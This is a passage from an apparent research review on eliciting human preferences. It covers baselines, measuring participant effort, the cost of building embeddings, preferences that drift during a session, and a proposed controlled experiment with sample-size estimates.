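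Another useful baseline is to use the same setting for everyone. In the study by Ali and colleagues, six participants had almost the same weights, and their fitted utilities predicted 84 of their 90 held-out answers. A fixed weight of 0.87 on true positives would probably have predicted almost as many without any questions. As a baseline, Ali and colleagues suggest asking people to guess how much worse one mistake is than the other.

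For chatbots, a model trained on everyone's preferences is a strong baseline for judging personalisation. In *PRISM-X*, people rated the personalised fine-tuned model 5.8 points out of 100 higher than the generic one. They rated the model fine-tuned on pooled preferences 4.3 points higher than the generic one, so about three quarters of the improvement required no personalisation.

### Counting the human effort

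The number of questions can be a misleading measure of effort. At the speeds seen in earlier studies, ten minutes would allow about 110 choices among wheels, 35 settings of one face slider, 11 settings of four face sliders, or five exoskeleton gaits. The answers also contain different amounts of information. Researchers should report minutes and the number of options people looked at, as well as the number of questions.

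Building the embedding also takes data, such as the nearly one million similarity judgements used to make Canal's map of foods. Other methods need examples of behaviour instead, and Dennler and colleagues say that large, varied collections of good robot movements are often difficult and costly to obtain.

Suppose building an embedding takes 2,000 judgments and reduces the number of questions per user from 100 to 20. If judgments and questions take equal effort, the 80 questions saved per user make up for the initial work after 25 users. A pretrained text embedding may take the designer almost no effort, but someone still has to check that it contains the relevant preferences.

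*Bayesian Optimization of High-dimensional Outputs with Human Feedback* describes an embedding designed to reconstruct outputs and predict human judgments. Using the same answers to build an embedding and to find a person's favourite output saves effort. But researchers must keep the test answers out of both steps, or the measured accuracy on them will be too high.

### Preferences that change during the session

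A person's preferences may change as they see more options, whereas a simulated user's usually stay fixed. Suppose someone's favourite point on a line is 0.3. In golden-section search, they prefer 0.382 to 0.618, then 0.236 to 0.382, so the search discards everything above 0.382. If their favourite then moves to 0.5, they will choose the higher option in every later comparison, but the search will finish close to 0.382 because it can't return to the range it discarded.

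General preferences can be much more stable. In *PRISM-X*, 92% of participants agreed that a description they had written two years earlier still reflected how they wanted AI to behave. But someone who still wants concise answers can change their mind about how long a particular answer should be.

Tiredness may also look like a change in preferences. Gröner and Chiou suspected that a slow interface had tired some participants and left mainly those willing to make quick, minimal edits. To detect either problem, researchers can repeat a few early comparisons at the end, with the options swapped. They should also repeat some comparisons after only a few questions, to see how often people change their answers by chance.

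### A fair test

To find out whether one-dimensional questions help, researchers would have to keep everything else the same. They could do this with images as follows:

1. Take one embedding and keep its first 4, 8 or 16 components.
2. Have each person use three methods at each number of dimensions, in random order. Both options in a question lie on one line through the current favourite, or the algorithm chooses them freely, or they are random.
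3. Show two options per question, and use the same model to estimate utility for all three methods.
4. Save the predicted favourite after 20 questions and again after a fixed number of minutes.
5. Have people compare the methods' predicted favourites without knowing which method found them. Include one default image that is the same for everyone.
6. Add held-out comparisons, including some repeated questions and some pairs that have nearly the same coordinates but look different.

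Owaki and colleagues came closest to this design. The same 40 people made the same number of choices with the same algorithm in each of two spaces, but the study compared the spaces rather than types of question.

The test would need more people than most of these studies had. If each person makes one final choice between the results of two methods, and 60% truly prefer one of them, the test needs about 200 people for an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level. If 70% prefer it, the test needs about 50. With 14 people, as in the avatar and robot studies, about 90% would have to prefer the same method to give the same chance.

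Asking 20 questions for each of the nine combinations would take 15 minutes at five seconds per question. With exoskeleton gaits, at two minutes per question, the same 180 questions would take six hours, so each wearer could test only a few combinations in one session.
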